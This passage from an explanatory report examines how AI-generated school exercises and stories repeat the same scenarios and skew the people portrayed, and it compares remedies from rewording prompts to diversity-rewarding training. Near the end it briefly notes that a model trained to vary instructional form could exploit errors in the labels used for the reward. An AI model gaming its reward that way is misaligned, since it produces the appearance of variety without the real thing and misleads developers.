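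The result from the first school also gives some reason to worry less about many pupils receiving the same example. All 82 pupils got identical problems, and in most cases they preferred the generated one. A shared scenario can evidently appeal to a whole year group when teachers choose it with those pupils in mind, at least for four weeks. It is unknown whether superhero problems would still appeal to pupils after a full term.

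## Whose lives appear in the repeated scenarios

When a model repeats a scenario, it also repeats the kinds of people in it. If it repeatedly writes word problems about children in towns, the share about children on farms can fall well below the share of real children who live on farms.

Suppose that 80% of the children in human-written problems live in a town and 20% on a farm. If training squares these shares and rescales them to total 100%, as in the example with metaphors for time, 94% of the model's problems will be set in towns and 6% on farms. A pupil who gets six problems from separate requests then has about a 30% chance of seeing a farm, compared with 74% under the original shares. Switching between models doesn't help if they all favour towns.

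Rare forms can also disappear altogether. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems turned "president" into the masculine French "président" disproportionately often. The feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared under repeated training.

Models similarly narrow the range of people when they invent workers. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of Americans in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, the share of workers given the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5. All four models produced too few Black workers, so a teacher could not correct this by switching between them.

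The group that appears most often in a model's output isn't always the largest in reality. Women are 23% of American chefs but were the majority of chefs in all four models' profiles. A model's default can therefore leave out a majority as well as a minority.

### Students in model-written stories

The largest study of characters in stories about learning, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Its 100 requests, none of which mentioned race or gender, asked for stories about Americans in class, at work, and with friends, siblings or partners. Each model answered each request 1,000 times.

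Half of the requests involved no difference in power between the characters. In the classroom versions of these, one student excelled in a subject. The other half gave one character more power than another, for example by having a star student help a struggling one.

The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". For race, they relied mainly on the first names of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. They divided each name among racial groups in proportion to the voters who had it, so "Sarah" counted as 74.9% White. The voter records had no separate categories for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander people, so they estimated those groups from names on Wikipedia.

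In the stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of characters were White by this measure, depending on the model and the type of story, compared with about 59% of the American population. Minority groups typically appeared at 22% to 66% of the rate expected from their share of the population. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

Minority characters were much more common in stories that required a character to struggle. The table shows how many classroom stories included some common names, out of about 75,000 stories of each type.

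| Name | Student who excels, with no power difference | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the stories with two students and the star in about 0.5%. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception, but only PaLM 2 used it for star students.

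In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Repetition inflates ratios like this one, because if a model keeps using one name for each role, each of those names will have an extreme ratio, whichever group it suggests. But repetition alone doesn't explain why names from several minority groups mostly ended up in the same role.

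First names also don't reliably show how pupils see a character. For example, a Black pupil called John may not read "John" as White. The counting method partly accounts for this, but it can't show who feels left out.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is the set of profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected. White characters were over-represented in the earlier experiment, but the share of White workers in these profiles was on average 31 percentage points below the real figure. The share of Black workers was still too low, by 9 points, while Hispanic and Asian workers were over-represented by 17 and 12 points.

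That reversal may have more to do with the request than with the models' age. The profile form had a field for ethnicity, whereas the stories left race to be inferred from a name. Both studies included a version of GPT-4, which produced too many White characters in the stories and too few in the profiles. Each profile describes only one person, so the profiles can't show whether newer models still cast minority students as the ones who need help.

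In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They counted only characteristics stated outright in a text and did not infer race from names. When the request didn't ask for such characteristics, they could compare all six models only on gender. So the racial mix of the characters that current models invent when the request doesn't specify race remains largely unknown.

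### Defaults in stories for children

Generated stories set in different countries can describe much the same life. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. National symbols and themes changed with the country, but the plot rarely did. In the usual plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. These were general stories from a single model, so they don't show whether other models favour the same plot.

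Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased Tales* that children's stories about non-Western children put more weight on heritage, tradition and family than those about Western children. A pupil in Lagos or Tehran could read many stories set nearby and seldom find one about a child with an ordinary modern life.

The cultural details can also be wrong. For *TALES* (2025), 108 people from 71 regions of India checked stories by six models. They found misrepresentations in stories from all six, especially of food, social practices and social norms. The problem was worse for lesser-known regions and for stories in Indian languages. The same models answered direct questions about these cultures with high accuracy, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

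Gender has a smaller but very consistent effect. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for families from 35 countries. Half the requests were for a daughter and half for a son, but they were otherwise identical. Words about acting and achieving were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and words about warmth and relationships were 6.7% less frequent. Both differences had the same direction for every country when results were pooled across models.

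In a 150-word story, the first difference amounts to less than half a word. The word counts only weakly matched human readers' impressions of how active the characters were, though they matched impressions of warmth better. A child would hardly notice the difference in one story. It could matter over hundreds of stories, but the study did not measure effects on children.

Results in English may not apply to other languages. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages with three small models. In the two larger models, words about caring for others were more common in stories about girls in every language. Other patterns varied by language, particularly for Llama 3.1. The smallest model showed almost no gender differences, but only because its stories were so generic, which means that a lack of variety can make a model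 look fair.

People's stories often default to male characters too. The University of Washington (2026) describes earlier research on 300 popular children's books, in which most of the common kinds of animal were usually male. Frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When 1,300 people completed short animal stories, every kind of animal was more likely to be male.

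*Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports a similar test of six models with 23,800 animal stories. About 41% of the stories had a male animal, close to the 40% in stories that people completed, although GPT-5.1 reached 65%. Only 2.2% had a female animal, and the rest gave the animal no gender. When the models did choose a gender, it was male 95% of the time, an imbalance that may be easy to miss because so many stories avoided gender.

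These characters are storybook animals rather than people in mathematics problems, and none of these studies compares generated characters with those in school textbooks. We therefore can't tell from them whether pupils would see a narrower range of lives if their school replaced its textbooks with generated exercises.

### When teachers ask for diversity

A teacher who notices the default may ask for more diverse problems. Lucy and colleagues built ten request templates from teachers' suggestions, and three of them asked for "culturally responsive" or "culturally competent" problems. One described a class with many nationalities, races, languages and kinds of family.

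Some teachers who reviewed the results found attempts such as activities about "celebrating diversity" superficial. One wrote, "culturally responsive leads to an African village?", and doubted that this was relevant to most US pupils. Another pointed out that public schools in their state could not legally teach a problem mentioning same-sex marriage and non-binary people.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that the requests may have said too little about the class. The templates did not name a town or describe what the pupils did outside school, so the model had to fill in the details of a different culture itself. A village in Africa is a new scenario, but pupils in Ohio may find it no closer to their lives than the usual one. These were teachers' opinions of models from 2023. Of the 16 teachers, 14 were White and two were Black, and the researchers did not ask any pupils.

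Naming a group in a prompt can also make the generated characters more alike. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models described themselves as people from various groups. The descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people varied less in meaning than those of other racial and ethnic groups, and contained more words that set the group apart from others. If a teacher asks for problems about Mexican families and always gets the same family party, the problem set includes more groups but shows hardly any more variety in how people live.

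Developers' attempts to add diversity may also produce uniform characters. Zheng and colleagues asked six models for an American chief executive 30 times each, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women. In the profiles from Gemini 2.5, 85% of software developers were women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected. These characters challenge a stereotype, but replacing all-male chief executives with all-female ones does not add variety.

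### Three aims for representation

Whether the share of women among those chief executives is a problem depends on what it should match. It could match women's share of chief executives in the United States (33.0%), their share of residents (49.8%), or an equal split between genders (50%). Zheng and colleagues point out that the generated texts can't show which figure to use.

Schools mainly choose between three aims: matching the pupils in the room, matching the wider population, and showing pupils lives unlike their own. The table compares four sets of 20 problems for a class in which 80% of pupils live on farms, in a country where 20% of children do. The last column gives the share of problems with unfamiliar settings for the group of pupils who see the fewest of them.

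| Problems in the set | Changes needed to match the class | Changes needed to match the country | Smallest share of unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 town | 16 | 4 | 0% |
| 16 town, 4 farm | 12 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 town, 10 farm | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 town, 16 farm | 0 | 12 | 20% |

A different set is best for each aim. A class average would be a poor measure of pupils' exposure to unfamiliar settings. The all-town set would score 80%, the highest of the four, because most of the class lives on farms, but the pupils from town would see only town settings.

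The argument for matching scenarios to the class is that pupils should recognise themselves in them. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research which found that people who did not see themselves in a profession were less likely to consider it attainable. But a teacher who matches by group has to guess what that group is like. Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that when a child's interests are unknown, gender should not restrict the roles and activities in the story. Matching pupils' stated interests, as in the trial with superhero problems, avoids some of this guessing.

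Matching characters to the population doesn't require the teacher to describe the class, and it suits material for a whole country. The measure is a group's share of characters divided by its share of the population, where 1 is a perfect match. Small groups would still appear rarely, though. If a group makes up 1% of the population and a pupil reads 100 problems a year, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes anyone from the group.

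It is also unclear which population to use. For general requests, Zheng and colleagues prefer residents to current job-holders, because copying the workforce would reproduce the effects of past discrimination and unequal access. On this view, about half of the engineers in mathematics problems should be women, even though women make up only 15% of American engineers. They accept that a simulation of the workforce would need to use current job-holders instead.

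A school that wants to show pupils a wider range of lives could instead count the different kinds of lives in a set of problems or give each kind an equal share. Both methods depend on how the kinds are defined. If there are two categories and one of them, "farm", is split into "dairy farm" and "fruit farm", equal shares would give farms two-thirds of the problems instead of half. When Zheng and colleagues replaced population shares with equal shares as the standard, individual scores changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models' outputs were the same. Some scores rose and others fell, so each model's overall score changed by at most 0.07.

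A school could meet any of these targets with a set of scenarios in which the farm children always need help from the town children. To detect that, it would also have to compare how often each group gives and receives help, as Shieh and colleagues did. Counting mentions of culture would miss the pattern too, because a mention may be only an added example. Multicultural content appeared in 6% of chatbots' civics activities, and in nearly all of those it was only an added example.

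## What widens the range of generated material

Remedies for this lack of diversity range from rewording a request, which takes a teacher a few seconds, to retraining the model, which takes specialist staff and a lot of computing. Some mostly add new words, others add new scenarios, and few change the kind of work that pupils do.

### Rewording the request and changing settings

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using 12 topics and 15 models and collecting 50 answers from each model every time. The first only added the word "creative". The second asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés. The third told the model to draw inspiration from an unexpected domain, and the fourth told it that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something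 different.

All five reworded prompts increased the spread of the answers' embeddings on most measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers from about 44 to 120. It also produced the shortest answers, so extra length can't explain the gain. The increase was clear within each model's answers but weaker between models, and on one measure the models moved no further apart. Rewording therefore seems to reduce repetition within a model more than similarity between models.

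The ideas changed less than the embeddings. A language model labelled the core idea of each answer, with these results:

| | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18–20% |
| Answers that fitted no single idea | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

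The small rise in the effective number was not statistically significant. About twice as many answers could not be classified, and these may contain new ideas or just vague ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers stayed as good. Asking for a probability problem "without clichés" would probably produce fewer problems about bags of balls, but an exercise has to be clear in a way that a metaphor does not.

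Changing the temperature is just as quick for anyone with access to the setting, but it achieves less. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked a model to invent random people and found that quality fell sharply at higher temperatures. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values expressed in the answers. Jiang and colleagues tried a filter against improbable tokens, but Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by the filter's inventors, in which it had no advantage over ordinary sampling.

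### Asking for many answers at once

When a model writes a list, its input includes the items it has already written, whereas separate requests don't include earlier items. If a model uses a bag of balls 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that four separate requests will all produce one. In a list, using a bag in one item can make the model less likely to use another.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. They prompted a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" for everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, and used another model to judge the values in the answers. At least one of the four answers leaned towards traditional values in 15% of cases when the model wrote them separately, and in 60% when it wrote them together. For answers that stressed economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

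Sets of answers that one model wrote together also worked better than separate answers from 21 models for training a model on people's differing preferences. So a teacher with a few spare minutes may gain more by asking one chatbot for a list than by asking several chatbots the same question, though nobody has compared the two with exercises.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for five answers, each with an estimate of its probability, and can restrict the list to answers with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed both this method and the typicality-bias account of convergence, reason that each form of request has its own typical response, so a request for one joke produces the most typical joke and a request for several produces a typical list. A request for jokes with probabilities should produce something closer to the spread of jokes in the pretraining text.

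In a test with American states, models asked only to name one kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities instead, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large pretraining dataset. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they are not a reading of its internal calculations.

In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for single requests. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

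| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from also asking for each answer's probability. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A teacher could reasonably start by asking for a plain list.

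Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality dropped when they asked for too many answers at once, so they usually asked for five at a time. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### What lists do to exercises and feedback

Tan and colleagues tried both methods on mathematics problems and essay comments, requesting 20 items at a time. In the negatively correlated prompt, they requested responses representing "diverse instructional values". The table gives results for the mathematics problems with names and numbers masked. Higher figures again mean less variety.

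| Writer | Prompt | Word overlap | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | 0.879 | 0.693 |
| | Verbalized | 0.716 | 0.528 |
| | Negatively correlated | 0.693 | 0.532 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 0.849 | 0.603 |
| | Verbalized | 0.615 | 0.475 |
| | Negatively correlated | 0.600 | 0.464 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Plain | 0.825 | 0.647 |
| | Verbalized | 0.937 | 0.587 |
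| | Negatively correlated | 0.923 | 0.657 |

Gemini's problems became about as varied as the human-written ones on both measures, and GPT-5.2 closed most of the gap in similarity. The small Llama model repeated more wording than before, perhaps because it reused one sentence pattern throughout the list.

The work required of pupils changed much less. Across the models, the share of problems that required a computation fell from 81% to 64%, still well above the 49% in the human-written curriculum. Problems that required pupils to analyse reasoning, connect representations or create something of their own remained about as rare. Vocabulary grew by 91% in problems about interpreting a quantity and by 74% in those about evaluating a claim, but each type still made up less than 5% of the total.

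New names and numbers also account for part of the improvement. In mathematics, masking them removed 25% to 51% of the reduction in word overlap for the two commercial models. Masking narrows the range of all such scores, so these percentages may overstate the contribution of names and numbers.

Essay comments improved less, and those asking for a mechanical fix became only 9% less common. Gemini's repetitive spelling corrections on the censorship essay came from verbalized sampling. Some models also became less accurate. For Qwen 3.6, the share of accurate comments fell from 88% to 75%.

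The word overlap of the two commercial models fell by about a third, averaged over both tasks. Tan and colleagues report a remaining gap with people of 66%, but the scores in their results table give about 30%. With the smaller figure, the prompts look more effective at varying wording. The finding about computation is unaffected because it comes from separate labels.

Neither prompt mentioned the kinds of task that were missing, and a model can satisfy a request for "diverse instructional values" by changing the topic. A teacher who wants pupils to explain a mistake can ask the model for that kind of task. Tan and colleagues did not test such specific requests, so their results apply only to general requests for diversity.

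A varied list also adds little variety across classes if teachers get similar lists and all use the first problem. Software could avoid this by showing each teacher a randomly chosen problem.

### Separating the idea from the exercise

A model that has to find a scenario and satisfy a curriculum requirement at the same time may settle on the first scenario that fits. CreativeDC, a prompt by Nguyen and colleagues, splits the work into two stages. In the first, the model lists unusual objects and situations related to a theme and ignores the concept pupils will practise. In the second, it chooses one idea and builds an exercise on the required concept. If the idea doesn't work, the model can go back and pick another.

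Suppose the theme is a swimming pool and the concept is probability. The first stage might list coloured floats in a crate, broken lockers, lost goggles and a wave machine with a faulty timer. Choosing the floats would bring back the bag of balls. Choosing the lockers could lead to this exercise:

> The pool has 40 lockers, and 6 have broken locks. Maya is given a locker at random. What is the probability that its lock works?

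Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Python programming with one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. They combined four themes, such as cooking and board games, with five concepts, such as loops and lists, and generated 50 tasks for each combination. A second model checked that each task was relevant, understandable and solvable, partly by writing a solution and running the task's own tests on it.

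CreativeDC produced about 12 distinct usable tasks out of 50, as measured by the Vendi score, while a plain request produced about 8. Telling the model to "think step by step" was no better than the plain request, so the gain came from searching for ideas separately, not just from more reasoning.

Three experts in programming education also sorted tasks by meaning and found about 16 groups of usable tasks for CreativeDC and 9 for step-by-step prompting. In paired comparisons, they judged the CreativeDC task more novel 97% of the time and found the two methods' tasks equally difficult. All the tasks they saw were about variables, and each expert judged a different theme, so the study can't show how much experts would agree with one another.

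With 12 distinct tasks out of 50, there was still a lot of repetition. Every task also required pupils to write a program, so the instructional form never varied. Novelty can also make a task harder for beginners. One expert praised a task about trading recorded personal experiences as currency, but a new programmer would have to understand that idea before starting on the code.

Changing the language in which a model reasons can also lead it to different ideas. Xu and Zhang (2026) report in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* that combining answers from a model that reasoned in several languages widened the overall range of answers and covered more cultural knowledge. This is harder for a teacher to set up than a two-stage prompt, but a tool could do it in the background.

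### Planning the variety in advance

All the methods so far leave the choice of scenario to the model. A teacher can make that choice instead, and decide on the instructional form as well. The grid below combines four scenarios with three forms:

| | Compute | Explain a mistake | Connect two representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bag** with 3 red and 2 blue balls | Find the probability of red. | Omar says it is 1/2 because there are two colours. | Match the bag to one of three spinners. |
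| **Spinner** that is half red, a quarter blue and a quarter green | Find the probability of red. | Maya says it is 1/3 because there are three colours. | Match the spinner to a bar chart of 200 spins. |
| **Drawing pin** that landed point up in 60 of 100 throws | Estimate the probability of point up. | Omar says it is 1/2 because there are two ways to land. | Match three sets of results to points on a probability line. |
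| **Bus** that was early 5 times, on time 7 times and late 3 times | Estimate the probability that it is on time. | Maya says it must be on time today because it was late yesterday. | Match the record to a pie chart. |

The teacher makes one request for each of the twelve combinations of scenario and form, specifying both in the request. If each problem matches its instructions, the set covers every combination.

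Leaving the choice to the model gives no such guarantee. Suppose 55% of its problems use the bag and 15% use each of the other scenarios, while 90% require a computation and 5% take each of the other forms. If scenario and form are independent, twelve separate requests fill only 4.6 cells on average, and there is a 54% chance that none of the problems requires pupils to explain a mistake. The teacher would need about 400 requests for a 95% chance of getting a problem of that kind in the bus scenario. Even if the model used all twelve combinations equally often, twelve requests would fill 7.8 cells on average, and only about one in 19,000 sets of twelve requests would fill every cell.

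A teacher with time for only four problems can still include every scenario and every form, for example by having students compute with the bag, explain the spinner mistake, match the drawing-pin results and compute with the bus. The grid also makes checking easier, because anyone can tell from a single problem whether it involves a bus and requires an explanation.

The columns could come from the nine task types that Tan and colleagues used. Besides the three above, these are recalling a fact, interpreting a quantity, constructing a representation, creating an example, classifying objects and evaluating a claim. The rows are better chosen locally, because if every school used these four scenarios, pupils everywhere would get the same drawing-pin example. A class could collect data on its own bus or count what the canteen throws away.

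A grid doesn't prevent repetition within a cell. The CreativeDC experiment used a grid of twenty combinations of theme and concept, and a plain request for 50 tasks in one combination still gave only about eight distinct ones. The calculation shows that planning covers the listed combinations, but there seem to be no classroom trials of such grids with generated exercises.

### Borrowing from pupils, people and other models

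Pupils' interests can readily supply the rows of a grid. Christ and colleagues' word-problem generator takes both an interest and a curriculum standard as inputs. They had teachers and language models evaluate more than 11,000 generated problems, then trained a model with 12 billion parameters on the teachers' judgements. It matched larger open models, and its problems were more similar to human-written ones than those from existing models. However, a model could achieve this similarity without much variety, for example by imitating one popular type of textbook problem.

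Banks of human-written items avoid the model's habits. A school could take problems from a free curriculum, such as the one Tan and colleagues used for comparison, label them by scenario and form, and use them to fill the grid. It would ask a model only to adjust the numbers or the reading level. Writing and labelling the bank takes work, and every class that uses it draws on the same problems, as with a textbook.

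Using several models is a less certain way to add variety, because many of them tend to produce the same things. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that chooses a model for each request, on the grounds that no single model gives the most varied output on every task. For a single teacher, it is simpler to write "at a bus stop" into the request, and this works even if every available model would otherwise have produced a bag.

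### Steering a tool away from its usual answer

Toolmakers can also show users how ordinary an answer is. The writing tool in *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) first answers a request 12 times and averages the answers' embeddings. It displays the answers on a map, with the crowded area in yellow, and users move a slider to choose how far from that area the next text should be.

To vary its output, the tool compares a larger model with a smaller one and lowers the score of tokens that the smaller model favours. It also penalises words from phrases that recur in the first 12 answers. Other controls block very improbable words, because the text became incoherent when these were allowed.

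In tests on 1,500 outputs, embedding diversity rose by 85% to 167%, and common phrases appeared 43% to 95% less often. Sixteen regular users of AI for creative work rated the texts more useful and coherent than ordinary output. Eleven of them would use the strongest setting for several kinds of task, compared with three for the ordinary version.

The method needs the models' token scores, which many commercial services don't fully provide. At stronger settings, texts also became less relevant to the request. Penalising common phrases could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a phrase like "at random" may recur because the exercise makes no sense without it. Showing teachers the map without applying the penalties might be safer, since they would at least see that their exercise is the usual one.

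### Training on human examples

Training is the most expensive remedy, but it could spare teachers from asking for variety. Tan and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on small models from Meta and Alibaba. They trained the models on human-written problems from half of the mathematics units and on teachers' comments from half of the essay assignments, then tested them on the rest. For preference tuning, they paired each human text, marked as preferred, with a generated text marked as rejected.

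Supervised fine-tuning lowered word overlap by 12.6% and embedding similarity by 20.6%, while preference tuning lowered them by 10.9% and 16.0%. The range of tasks hardly changed. Computing and constructing still made up 96% of the mathematics problems after training, although the human examples were much more varied.

Preference tuning also made one of the models, Llama 3.1, worse at writing mathematics problems. The share that pupils could solve fell from 93% to 76%, and the share that were understandable from 96% to 82%. For the essay comments, human and generated texts differed so obviously in style that the models could tell them apart almost at once, which left little training signal for learning anything about teaching.

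Supervised fine-tuning changed the form of the essay comments. The models learned to ask questions as the teachers did, but they asked too many and did not learn when a question helps. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the generated comments, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments used for training. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did, using stock remarks such as "Why is this relevant?" Only about 75% of the generated comments were accurate.

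The models were small and lightly trained, with at most two passes over several hundred mathematics problems. Skobelev and colleagues' results with survey answers suggest that training on more human data could work better, provided that forms that were rare in the original data were no longer rare in the larger set.

### Rewarding variety during training

Another approach is to change what training rewards. Ordinary preference tuning often contrasts the best answer with the worst, however common either is. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, takes rarity into account. For each request, the model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores their quality. The method then selects the rarest answer from the good ones as preferred and the most common from the poor ones as rejected. Four probability problems illustrate the choice:

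| Problem | Quality | Frequency | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem about a bag | Good | Common | None |
| Clear problem about a bus | Good | Rare | Preferred |
| Bag problem with a missing number | Poor | Common | Rejected |
| Jumble of words | Poor | Rare | None |

The preferred answer must be good, so training does not reward nonsense. Training also discourages the model's habitual answers and its mistakes together, because the rejected answer is both common and poor.

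Before tuning with DivPO, Llama 3.1 gave the name Astrid to more than 10% of the people it invented. DivPO made the names, cities and jobs up to 45.6% more diverse than standard preference tuning did, at similar quality. In a second test, the reported increase in story diversity was 74.6%, but each "story" was a list of five keywords for a given title, which is far from a usable reading passage.

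*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) goes further by training one model to play several numbered roles. Six roles answer the same request, and each answer earns a reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five:

diversity reward = (1 − highest cosine similarity to another answer) ÷ 2

Basing the reward on distance from the nearest answer prevents identical problems from earning anything. Suppose five roles write identical bag problems and the sixth writes about a bus, with a similarity of 0.7 to the others. The bus problem earns 0.15 and the bag problems earn nothing. If the reward used average distance, each bag problem would earn 0.03 only because the bus problem was in the set.

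An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Penalties for excessive length and for switching languages discourage the model from using either to make its answers look different. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its diversity score on a set of open requests was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version trained with DivPO, and it also did better on general tests of ability. If the request leaves out the role number, the model gives an ordinary single answer, which suits questions with only one correct reply.

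*PRISM* (2026) also aims to let users switch variety on, and tests this on reasoning in mathematics and programming. The variety there is meant to help a model find different solutions during further training, not to give pupils different problems.

No published study has tested any of these methods on school exercises, and what pupils gained would depend on how diversity was measured. Rewarding embedding distance could produce problems about a bus, a spinner and a canteen that all still required a computation. *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that other measures can replace embedding distance. A developer could reward differences in instructional form, using labels like those of Tan and colleagues, but the model could then exploit errors in the labels.

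### Who can apply each remedy

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Test on teaching material |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Teacher or toolmaker | None; tested on metaphors |
| List of answers | Teacher or toolmaker | More varied text, few new task types |
| Ideas first, exercise second | Teacher or toolmaker | More distinct Python tasks |
| Planned grid | Teacher, school or toolmaker | None |
| Human-written item bank | School or publisher | Human problems more varied than models' under plain requests |
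| Steering away from usual answers | Toolmaker with access to token scores | None; tested on creative and general writing |
| Training on human examples | Developer, or toolmaker using an open-weight model | Small gains, some loss of quality |
| Rewarding variety | Developer, or toolmaker using an open-weight model | None; tested on names, ideas and creative writing |

Teachers can start using the first four today, but each takes some of the time they turned to AI to save, because someone has to read the list or plan the grid. Toolmakers could do that work once for everyone by adding a menu of task types to the form teachers already fill in and rotating the scenarios automatically.

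Toolmakers can also see what the tool has already given to a teacher's colleagues. With suitable privacy protection, a tool could keep a record for each school and offer the bus problem to a teacher whose pupils met the bag problem last week. Training a more varied model can make repeats less likely, but the tool needs a record of earlier material to warn a teacher before one happens.
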